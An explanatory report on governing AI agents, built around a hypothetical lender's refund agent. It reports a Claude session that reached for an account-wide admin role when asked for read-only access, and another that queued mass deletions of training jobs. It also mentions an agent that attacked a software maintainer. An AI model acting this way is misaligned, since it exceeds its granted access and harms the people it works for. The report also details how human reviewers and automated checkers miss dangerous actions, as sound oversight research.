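The degree-of-autonomy score, by Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, is for financial institutions, so it is the closest to the lender's situation. The assessor rates the agent's possible impact (*I*) from 1 to 10 and its autonomy (*A*) from 1 to 5. Each tool adds a weight, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers, and the total for tools (*T*) cannot exceed 20. The score is then:

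*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

The maximum score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or above are in the top risk tier, and those that score below 15.2 are in the bottom tier. The cap on *T* prevents a long list of harmless tools from inflating the score. An agent that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2, while one that executes trades without review scores 35.2.

Suppose the lender rates the impact of small refunds at 4 and the agent's autonomy in issuing them at 5, and counts three tools: payments (5), changes to payment dates (2.5) and customer records (0.5). The score is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 8 = 15.2, which just reaches the middle tier. But the agent fits autonomy level 4 about as well, where routine actions go unreviewed and exceptions go to a person. Rating its autonomy at 4 would lower the score to 12.8, which is in the bottom tier.

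The formula also lowers the score sharply when a person must approve the agent's actions. An agent with the maximum impact of 10 and the maximum tool score of 20 would score only 14 if a person had to approve every action, which is again in the bottom tier. Such a low score is reasonable only if the person reliably catches dangerous actions.

A more basic objection is that these scores multiply ratings that only show rank. An autonomy rating of 4 means more autonomy than a 2, but not twice as much. The order of the products can therefore depend on how someone numbered the steps. For example, an agent with impact 8 and autonomy 2 scores 16, while one with impact 3 and autonomy 5 scores 15, so the first looks riskier. If the top step of the autonomy scale were numbered 6 instead of 5, the second agent would score 18 and look riskier than the first.

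This objection is right about the degree-of-autonomy score. It also applies to AURA, because an average only makes sense if the step from 0.2 to 0.3 means as much as the step from 0.8 to 0.9. It mostly doesn't apply to ARC. ARC's rules mention an average, but any agent whose average is high enough to matter already has at least one 2, so the highest score always determines the result. ARC still relies on the assumption that a 3 for persistent memory is as serious as a 3 for irreversible harm.

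The objection does not apply to multiplying probabilities by losses in money, because both are real quantities. The lender could still use the scores to decide which of its agents to examine first, provided it checks whether changing each rating by one step alters the order. It should not use a score to show that a risk is acceptable, or subtract one score from another to show how much a safeguard has reduced the risk.

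### The lender's refund errors

The lender doesn't need a score for refunds, because it can count errors. Suppose its tests suggest that the agent pays the wrong amount or the wrong person in 1% of small refunds and 2% of large ones. (The lender and these rates are hypothetical.) With 1,900 small and 100 large refunds a month, the lender should expect errors in 19 small refunds and 2 large ones, or 21 a month and about 250 a year.

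If a large refund is on average ten times the size of a small one, the two wrong large refunds cost about as much as the 19 wrong small ones.

The 1% error rate is only an estimate. If it came from 3 errors in 300 test cases, the 95% range for the true rate is 0.2% to 2.9%, or between 4 and 55 wrong small refunds a month. Even if the rates are exactly right, the lender would by chance have no wrong large refunds in about one month out of eight, so one such month proves very little. The average also doesn't show whether the errors are related. Nineteen wrong refunds could be unrelated mistakes spread over a month, or the result of a single fault that affected almost a third of one day's payments. The lender could fix a single fault with one correction, but only if somebody noticed the pattern.

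All 21 errors are the agent's, counted before anyone reviews its work. Only the two large ones go to a clerk before payment, and how many of those are still paid incorrectly depends on the clerk's catch rate, the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops.

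## Testing whether human oversight catches errors

The lender has to measure how often its clerks catch errors, because its ordinary records show that a clerk approved a payment, but not whether she checked it. From December 2027, the quality of this oversight will also be a legal question for credit limits, where the agent is a high-risk system.

### What Article 14 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to supply it in a form that enables the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

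- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of their own automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

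The lender's overseer is the credit officer. She would need to know, for example, that the agent overlooks income from a second job, and have the authority to set a different limit. The provision on automation bias is the weakest of the five, since a person can know about a bias and still have it. Article 14 mentions this bias particularly for systems that give people recommendations, like those the credit officer receives.

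Article 14 also requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The article doesn't specify how many checks each level of autonomy requires, and more autonomy doesn't always call for more approvals. An agent that works through the night cannot wait for a person at every step, so spending limits, alarms and somebody on call may be the proportionate measures. The law does set a number for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

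How closely humans must watch an agent is debatable. The forum post *Article 14 at runtime*, whose author promotes his own monitoring tool, calls for a recorded decision on every consequential action, while a reply says that the organisation must first justify giving the agent those powers. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, but a provider would struggle to call oversight effective if the overseers approved nearly every bad recommendation in a test.

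### Before, during or after the action

A person can approve each action beforehand, watch the agent as it works, or review what it did later. Only approval beforehand reliably keeps a wrong payment from leaving the account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two versions of prior approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the user confirms the proposed action. In the other, the agent hands control back to the user, who can change the details or add information before anything happens. The lender's clerks can only approve or reject, so when the agent has the right customer but the wrong sum, they cannot correct the sum.

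Live monitoring takes less of the user's time per action, but a user's silence may not mean approval. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants watched an agent handle manipulative websites. Letting the playback continue counted as approval and skipping counted as disagreement, so a participant who was satisfied and one who wasn't paying attention would have produced the same record.

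Later review can reveal patterns that nobody sees one case at a time, though it cannot prevent the first error. For example, someone who compares three months of decisions could notice that credit limits are falling in a single postcode, which a credit officer who handles one customer after another may never notice.

### Why supervision weakens as automation improves

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. The operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the hardest part of the job, and gets less practice at everything else. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's account of vigilance studies from around 1950, which found that when very little happens, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source for more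 than about half an hour.

A more accurate agent makes this harder. If the agent got 10% of large refunds wrong, a clerk who reviews five a day would receive a wrong one about every other day. At the lender's assumed rate of 2%, she receives about two a month, and at 0.2% she would receive two or three a year. Each correct refund gives her more reason to trust the next one. Her trust is partly reasonable, because at the 2% rate she could approve everything unread and be right 98% of the time. Automation bias begins when she trusts the agent instead of checking its work, and so follows a wrong recommendation or misses a problem because the agent did not flag it.

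*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to see how these effects change with the degree of automation. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people were less aware of what was happening and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. The lender's agent selects actions in every task where it proposes a refund or a limit.

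Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. This is a good reason for the lender to test its own staff rather than use a laboratory figure, but it doesn't imply that the staff will do better.

### Experiments with AI agents

People can work hard at oversight and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents. They tested the code and inspected its output, but left out the one check that would have revealed a hidden defect, and sometimes they misread the results. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. An employer therefore learns little from asking reviewers how sure they are or counting the documents they opened.

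Showing people more of an agent's work does not necessarily help them catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how to present an agent's work for checking. Participants using an existing display, which listed every step with summaries in between, missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

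In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured how often people caught an AI agent's overreach. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised the agent through a simulated day of e-mails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

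The 34 participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. For another 44 participants, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for them to review, including all seven that overreached. These participants had fewer prompts to read but blocked only 53.9% of the seven. A third group wrote standing permission rules in advance and blocked a smaller share than either of the other groups. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

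Yan's figures partly reflect participants' preferences. Of the participants who had to approve or reject each action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Someone who approves an unrequested phone call may want it, so some "missed" actions may not have been mistakes. Participants also risked no real money or data, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

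### Anthropic's approval experiment

A much larger experiment tested people on clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic published it in August 2026, in the same announcement as the prompt injection tests of auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did not run the dangerous command.

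Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Auto mode's automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

The checker blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that the checker let through. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the checker alone. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the checker's 116 misses instead of six. An assessor who multiplied the two miss rates would therefore have overestimated the value of having both.

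Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the rate would also be high if they read every request, since most requests are safe. Users may scrutinize plans more because there are fewer of them and each one matters more, but they can reject a plan for being clumsy as well as for being dangerous.

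The last comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm here means harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

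### How much of it survives

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and auto mode lets customers run it for longer without interruption, so the company gains from a result that favours the checker. Anthropic also chose what to measure and what to publish. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no projects of their own to lose. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete her own database, or she might be so absorbed in her work that she clicked through it faster.

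The decline from 17% to 5% is also less reliable than it looks. Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned how late in a session each tester saw the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The study gives the checker's catch rate but not how many harmless commands it blocked, and a checker that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives both figures. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user intended, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.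 Anthropic says that auto mode cannot replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The session comparison is the weakest part. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would fall even if auto mode prevented no harm. A model graded the sessions, with no human grading, and it may well miss the same problems as the checker.

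After all these deductions, the result for the testers still stands as evidence about one kind of oversight, in which people answer frequent prompts while doing something else. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a modest bias to explain. Other companies have noticed the problem too. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Perplexity as well as Anthropic told the US government that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a reviewer. (They too sell agents, and fewer prompts make a product more pleasant to use.)

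But the 13.6% catch rate doesn't apply to human oversight in general. Yan's participants blocked a share more than four times as large, perhaps because the prompts were in plain language, supervision was their only task, and more than a third of the actions were out of scope. The 89% doesn't transfer to other work either. The data cover only Claude Code, although Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. The lender knows from the experiment that it can't take its clerks' vigilance for granted, but it doesn't know their catch rate.

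### Whether a duty of oversight can do harm

If people catch few errors, a law that makes them check could make matters worse. Green (2022) argued this after surveying 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people cannot do what the policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency can defend a bad system by pointing to the official who signs each decision, and the official may then take the blame. Even so, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

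One reply is that human oversight has no substitute. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents for flexible use, so nobody can list all their possible action sequences before release, and thorough testing costs more than most deployers can afford. People therefore have to judge an agent's behaviour while it runs. This establishes that oversight is needed, but Green could accept that and still doubt that people can provide it.

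The AI Act partly addresses this problem because it does not rely on oversight alone. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so human approval should not excuse a poor design. It is unclear whether companies will treat it that way.

Green's evidence also supports a narrower conclusion than his claim about what people cannot do. Catch rates differ widely between the 2026 experiments, which suggests that how the review is set up matters as well as who does it. But he is right that an organisation that relies on a reviewer to make a system safe should have to show that the reviewer catches errors.

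### A planted-error test

The most direct way to test whether human oversight catches errors is to give reviewers cases with known errors and count how many they stop. Errors that arise in real use are too rare to rely on, and a count of them would leave out any that everyone missed.

1. **Choose the errors.** Take them from the list of failure modes, and include subtle ones. Some should come with a reassuring summary from the agent that the customer's record contradicts. Each error must be unambiguous, and a colleague with unlimited time must be able to find it on the same screen. If she can't, the screen is at fault.
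2. **Make them harmless.** The payment system must refuse a planted payment even if the reviewer approves it. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when.
3. **Record catch rate, false alarms and time.** A false alarm is a correct action that the reviewer stops. Without that figure, a reviewer who rejects everything looks perfect.
4. **Vary the workload.** Give the same people a quiet day and a busy one, with different cases of equal difficulty. Half of them should have the busy day first.
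5. **Add cases without the agent.** Reviewers who work out some answers themselves provide a baseline for how much the agent's proposal misleads them.
6. **Repeat the test.** A new model, screen or team can change the result, and so can another six months of correct refunds.

Planted errors should be rare, since people look harder when they expect to find something. But if they are rare, it takes a long time to collect enough of them to measure the catch rate. A compromise is to plant errors more often than they occur in practice and to treat the measured rate as an overestimate.

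### The lender's reviewers

Suppose the invented lender tests four clerks on copies of old refunds. Each reviews 100 cases at the present pace of five a day, and another 100 in a single day, which is roughly the load if every refund needed a clerk's consent. One case in ten contains a planted error. These results are invented too:

| | 5 refunds a day | 100 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors stopped | 24 of 40 (60%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
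| Correct refunds stopped | 11 of 360 (3%) | 4 of 360 (1%) |
| Median time per refund | 4 minutes | 1 minute |

At a catch rate of 60%, the clerks stop 1.2 of the two wrong large refunds in an average month. The other 0.8 go out, along with all 19 wrong small ones, so 19.8 of the agent's 21 monthly errors still reach customers.

Requiring clerks to approve all 2,000 refunds, rather than only the large ones, would stop about five errors a month instead of one, at a catch rate of 25%, but it would protect less money. If a small refund counts as one unit of money and a large refund as ten, the 21 errors are worth 39 units. Requiring approval only for large refunds protects 12 of those units, while requiring it for all refunds protects 9.75, because the tired clerks miss more of the large errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports a similar result from a mathematical model of reviewers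 who tire, in which safety is highest when the system sends them only some of its actions.

The lender should not settle the question on 40 planted errors. If clerks had to approve everything, they would need to catch about 31% of errors to match the present arrangement financially. They caught 25% in the test, but the 95% range runs from about 14% to 40%, which includes 31%, even before allowing for differences between the four clerks. Planting more errors on busy days would narrow the range.

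The credit officer needs a different test, because she can alter a recommendation as well as reject it. The lender could have several officers decide customer files with known right answers, where some files include a wrong recommendation from the agent and others include none. If officers choose a bad limit in 10% of files without a recommendation and 35% of files with a wrong one, the 25-percentage-point difference measures their automation bias. The lender cannot use single files to test whether anyone would notice discrimination, but it could plant a discriminatory pattern in a set of past decisions and give the whole set to whoever reviews them.

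Nobody approves small refunds, so the lender can test only how soon someone notices a fault. It could add a series of duplicate payments to the service team's copy of the log and record how long someone takes to report them. At 63 small refunds a day, a real fault of this kind would affect about 190 customers if the team took three days to notice it.

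## Deciding what users can permit, stop and undo

The invented lender's clerks missed 40% of the planted errors even on quiet days, so their approval can't be the only control over the agent. The lender can also limit the agent's possible actions before it starts, interrupt it while it works, and correct the results afterwards. Earlier controls depend less on somebody noticing a mistake, but they tend to block more legitimate work.

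### Limits set before the agent starts

Narrow access rights, such as a read-only key to customer records, block actions outside those rights even if the agent attempts them. They take some work to set up, and the agent occasionally has to pass a legitimate request to a person.

Access controls usually fail because somebody grants broad access to save time, and agents can do this too. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and the automated checker in auto mode stopped it. The lender's agent should therefore not be able to grant access to itself or anyone else. Its payment key could also work only while a customer's refund case is open, and only for that customer.

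Spending and rate limits don't prevent the first mistake, but they cap the damage. Suppose the payment system stops at 90 small refunds a day, well above the usual 63 or so, and alerts the service team. If a fault made the agent pay every refund twice, it would reach the limit after 45 customers. Without the limit, it would overpay about 190 customers if the team took three days to notice. But if the counter resets every morning and nobody reads the alert, the agent will pay 45 duplicates a day. The limit also delays legitimate refunds. After a billing error that affected 500 customers, most of them would have to wait until somebody raised the limit.

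Approving a plan suits a large job like that one. The agent could list the 500 customers and the total sum, and a clerk might notice that the list includes people the lender had charged correctly. She would catch the misunderstanding before any money moved, and would make one decision instead of 500. But a plan takes longer to read than a single request, and the agent has to write it before opening every file. A vague plan gives little protection, because "correct the affected accounts" could cover almost anything the agent did next. The lender can avoid this by having the payment system accept only the customers and amounts on the approved list.

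### Approval, notice and the stop button

Requiring approval for each action can stop a specific mistake, but it delays the action and takes up a clerk's time. Its main weakness is that reviewers get tired, but even an attentive clerk can approve the wrong thing if the details change between her decision and the payment. Her approval should cover one amount and one account, and expire after an hour or so. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, also lets reviewers edit a proposed action, which the lender's clerks still can't do.

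A notice tells people what the agent is doing without making it wait. But people stop reading notices if hundreds arrive every day, and a notice that arrives after a payment can't prevent it. A short delay before payment solves the second problem. The lender could hold each small refund for an hour and send the customer the amount and the last digits of the account. She can tell more easily than any clerk that the account isn't hers. A fraudster who has changed her bank details may also have changed her phone number, so the message should go to her old contact details too.

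Stopping an agent may leave a task half done. Suppose a refund takes four steps: the agent closes the complaint, orders the payment, records the refund in the loan system and tells the customer. If a clerk stops the agent after the first step, the complaint looks settled but the customer hasn't been paid. If she stops it after the second, the money has gone but the loan system still shows a refund due, and a colleague may pay it again. Software engineers often group steps so that either all take effect or none do. The lender can't do that because the payment ends in another bank's system.

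The lender therefore needs an ordinary stop, which lets the agent finish the refund it has begun, and an emergency stop, which disables the payment key at once and gives staff a list of unfinished cases. The lender could also add a pause that preserves the agent's work. When the agent resumes, it should reread the customer's record, since a clerk may have paid the refund in the meantime.

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily cancel the commands it has already issued. In another session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If it hadn't, a user who stopped Claude might still have had to cancel the queued deletions separately.

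The stop also has to work without the agent's cooperation. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running kill switches on separate infrastructure that the agent cannot tamper with. Staff may hesitate to use a switch that cuts off every customer at once, so milder options are worth offering too. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework proposes a "containment ladder", in which operators first slow the agent's tool calls, then isolate sensitive resources, and shut the agent down permanently only in critical cases.

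### Why some actions cannot be undone

Whether the lender can undo an action depends largely on who holds the result. It can restore a payment date in its own loan system, but it can't take a refund back from another bank or make a customer forget what the agent told her about someone else's debts.

An assessor cannot always tell from a command's name whether it is reversible, because that can depend on the situation. For example, the command "git reset --hard" returns a programmer's code to its last recorded version. This is harmless if nothing has changed since, but otherwise it can destroy the only copy of newer work. Anthropic now gives auto mode's checker the state of the code before the checker evaluates such a command. The checker also looks at where code is being sent, because a routine transfer to a company's private store would be a leak if it went to a public one.

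To make undo possible, the system has to save the current state before each action, and for longer tasks it has to reverse several steps together. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions so that people can reverse them as a unit. Undo still fails if somebody has relied on the change. If a lender raises a customer's limit by mistake and she borrows the extra money, restoring the old limit doesn't cancel her debt. For actions like these, delaying the action is more useful than trying to reverse it later.

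### Which actions need a person

No lender can have a person approve every action in advance. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends human decisions at defined points, "calibrated to the risk, reversibility, and sensitivity of the action". The principle also covers live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, so a person does not always have to approve an action beforehand.

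By this principle, a clerk should also see small refunds to newly changed bank accounts, which the lender's rule misses because it considers only size. A large refund to the account from which a customer has repaid her loan for years is less worrying. (Whether an additional approval point is worth its cost depends on how many errors it stops and how long customers wait.)

The Consensus also allows organisations to relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. That makes sense for frequent, minor errors, but less for rare, serious ones. The lender will soon have thousands of small refunds to judge the agent by, but a year without a major leak of customer data is little evidence that the agent can't cause one.

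### When users switch the safeguards off

User control and safety conflict when the user can remove the safeguard. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code in June 2026 had written a rule that let it run shell commands without asking. Shell commands are typed instructions to a computer, which can delete files or send data elsewhere. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. Both figures appear to be shares of all active users. If so, almost everyone who wrote a rule permitted practically anything.

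The 49.5% figure was also rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing permission prompts with its own automated checker. They don't show how many of the sessions ran in an isolated environment, where an agent can do little damage. Even so, a provider that relies on permission prompts for safety can't assume its users will keep them on.

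Providers can set some limits that users can't change. OpenAI did this with Operator, its web-browsing agent, which declined certain high-risk tasks even when the user asked for them. The best argument for fixed limits is that users write a permission rule once, often in a hurry, and it then applies to situations they never considered. The rule might also expose the data of people who had no say in it.

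But the provider doesn't know the user's work. An engineer who deletes a test database every night has a good reason to allow that deletion. A limit that gets in the way can also drive users to something less safe. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely.

Anthropic's solution is a compromise. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores permission rules broad enough to let it run any code, and the checker is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination. But the user can switch to another mode, where her broad rules apply again, or run the command herself. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. She may approve prompts without much thought, although so many blocks might make her more careful. An organisation's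 administrators can add their own prohibitions and set the default mode for everyone.

Fixed limits are easiest to defend when the harm would fall on someone other than the user or couldn't be undone. A programmer who risks only her own files can reasonably decide for herself. But a clerk who turns on automatic approval for large refunds risks the lender's and customers' money, so she shouldn't have that option. The lender, not its supplier, should lock the setting, because the supplier can't know which refunds count as large.

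### What the borrower can do

The lender's staff can direct the agent, but the borrower can't, even though it handles her money. She can only contest the result, usually after it has affected her. An appeal can correct her case, and a series of appeals may reveal a pattern the staff had missed. But appeals take staff time, and they fail if the borrower doesn't know the lender has made a decision or if the person hearing the appeal only reads the same recommendation.

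Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

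The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this article broadly in its SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but would not say how it weighted the data, and argued that its clients made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU was also concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score and the bank could not have explained how SCHUFA calculated it.

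The invented lender has no such gap because it both runs the agent and makes the decision, so a court might treat its case differently. But the point about influence probably still applies. If the credit officer accepts nearly every recommendation without examining it, the decision may still fall under Article 22 even though she signs it. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove this, because the recommendations may be good. How often she rejects deliberately wrong recommendations is better evidence of whether she really decides.

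The agent also makes some decisions on its own, such as refusing a small refund. Most of these refusals are probably too minor for Article 22 to apply, but refusing to move a payment date could push a customer into default. The lender would be wise to offer a human review in every case rather than argue about which refusals meet the threshold.

To contest a decision, the borrower has to understand it. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises an Austrian case in which a mobile operator rejected a customer because of an automated credit assessment, although the contract would have cost only €10 a month. The company responsible must explain which of the customer's data it used and how, in a way she can understand. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but saying how far different data would have changed the result could help. If the company claims that the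 explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

To find out what drove the agent's recommendation, the lender should run the case again with, for example, a higher income and see whether the recommendation changes. Asking the agent for its reasons isn't enough, because a language model's explanation doesn't always match what determined its answer.

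Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a human makes a decision with the help of AI. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the deployer to explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision.

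Article 86 applies only if EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. In the lender's case, the borrower's right to an explanation would come from Article 86 if the credit officer really makes the decision, and from the GDPR if she only signs off on the agent's. The borrower should get an explanation either way, but Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new decision. If no other law does, the lender should offer a new decision voluntarily and have a different officer make it before seeing the agent's recommendation.

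The GDPR may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed on a negotiating position on simplifying it. Talks will start once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. An early compromise text no longer included a proposal to weaken Article 22, as the campaign group EDRi noted in *The Digital Omnibus*, but the final wording is not settled.

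### The lender's controls, action by action

The invented lender could add these controls to its original plan:

| Action | Limits that staff cannot switch off | What staff can do | Can staff undo it? | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Read-only access to the file of the customer who has logged in | Read the transcript, take over or end the chat | No; they can only send a correction | Ask for a person |
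| Changing payment dates | Only changes that the lender's rules allow | Decide exceptions, pause all changes | Yes, until the next collection | Object after receiving the notice; ask a person to review a refusal |
| Small refunds | A weekly total per customer, 90 payments a day, a one-hour hold | Cancel during the hold, approve payments to new bank details, stop the agent | Not after the hold, unless the recipient returns the money | Report a wrong account during the hold; ask a person to review a refusal |
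| Large refunds | No payment until a clerk releases that amount to that account | Approve, edit or reject | Not after payment, unless the recipient returns the money | Ask a second clerk to review a refusal |
| Credit limits | The agent cannot change a limit | Ignore, alter or follow the recommendation | Partly; they can restore the limit but not reverse what the customer has done since | Get an explanation and a new decision from another officer |

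Somebody must still be able to raise the daily limit after a billing error. The lender could allow only two managers to do this, require them to give a reason, and have the higher limit expire at the end of the day. The service team should be able to stop the agent without asking either manager.

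## Settling who answers for what the system does

Even with these controls, the hypothetical lender's agent will sometimes pay the wrong person. The lender should decide beforehand who answers for these mistakes, which means separating four questions: who caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, who must explain it, and who pays for it.

Different parties may be responsible for causing a loss, preventing it, explaining it and paying for it. Suppose a fraudster changes a customer's bank details and a lender's AI agent sends her refund to his account. The fraudster caused the loss. The lender had a duty to prevent it, and could have done so by having a clerk approve payments to new accounts. A complaints manager has to explain to the customer what happened, and may need records that only the software supplier holds. The lender pays the customer again, then tries to recover the money from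 the fraudster or perhaps the supplier.

The law firm Steptoe warns that it may be difficult to allocate responsibility for harm an agent causes among model developers, system providers, deployers and end users. Some of that difficulty comes from treating the responsibilities of these four parties as a single question.

### Harms that nobody could foresee

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can be held responsible for the harm a machine causes. Normally, people answer for a machine because they know roughly what it will do and can control it. If a machine learns from experience, its manufacturer and operator may be unable to predict its behaviour even in principle, so it seems unfair to blame either. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, an option he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional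 ideas of responsibility cannot close.

One reply is that somebody chose to deploy the machine, knowing it was unpredictable. A man who lets an untrained dog loose near a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though he couldn't predict which one. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2015) argued that responsibility gaps are not inevitable, because they depend on human choices about who answers for a technology.

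The disagreement is about what a person has to foresee to be responsible. The lender can't know which refund will go wrong, but its tests suggest that about 19 small refunds will go wrong each month. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, the lender is responsible for all 19. This argument is less convincing when the kind of harm is new. The anonymous owner of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, had deployed it to fix bugs and might reasonably not have expected it to insult anyone, though this excuse becomes less plausible as more incidents are publicised.

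Even when a harm was foreseeable, the person who deployed the agent may have done so carefully and for good reasons, and may not deserve blame. But a customer who has lost money needs an explanation and her money back whether or not anyone deserves blame, and the lender can promise both in advance without settling that question.

As an agent gains autonomy, responsibility also moves from the people who supervise it to the people who design and authorise its work. Zheng and colleagues describe this shift across their five levels of permitted autonomy. When people supervise the agent's actions (A3), their supervision still limits the harm. When nobody supervises individual steps (A4), failures tend to come from design errors, and when an organisation delegates decisions entirely (A5), failures reflect gaps in its governance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an agent should have no more autonomy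 than the organisation is prepared to answer for. The manager who decided that no clerk needs to see the lender's small refunds is therefore the person to name as responsible for them.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Organisations can also hold the wrong person responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, even though the operator may have had little control over the system.

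One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because a light in the control room showed only whether the system had signaled the valve to close, not whether the valve had closed. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

The lender's clerks could end up in the same position. In the invented test, clerks reviewing 100 refunds a day stopped only a quarter of the planted errors. If the lender disciplined a clerk for missing a real error at that pace, it would be punishing her for a workload somebody else set. But a clerk who has only five refunds to check, plenty of time and the full record bears some responsibility if she approves them unread.

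### Duties from the model provider to the deployer

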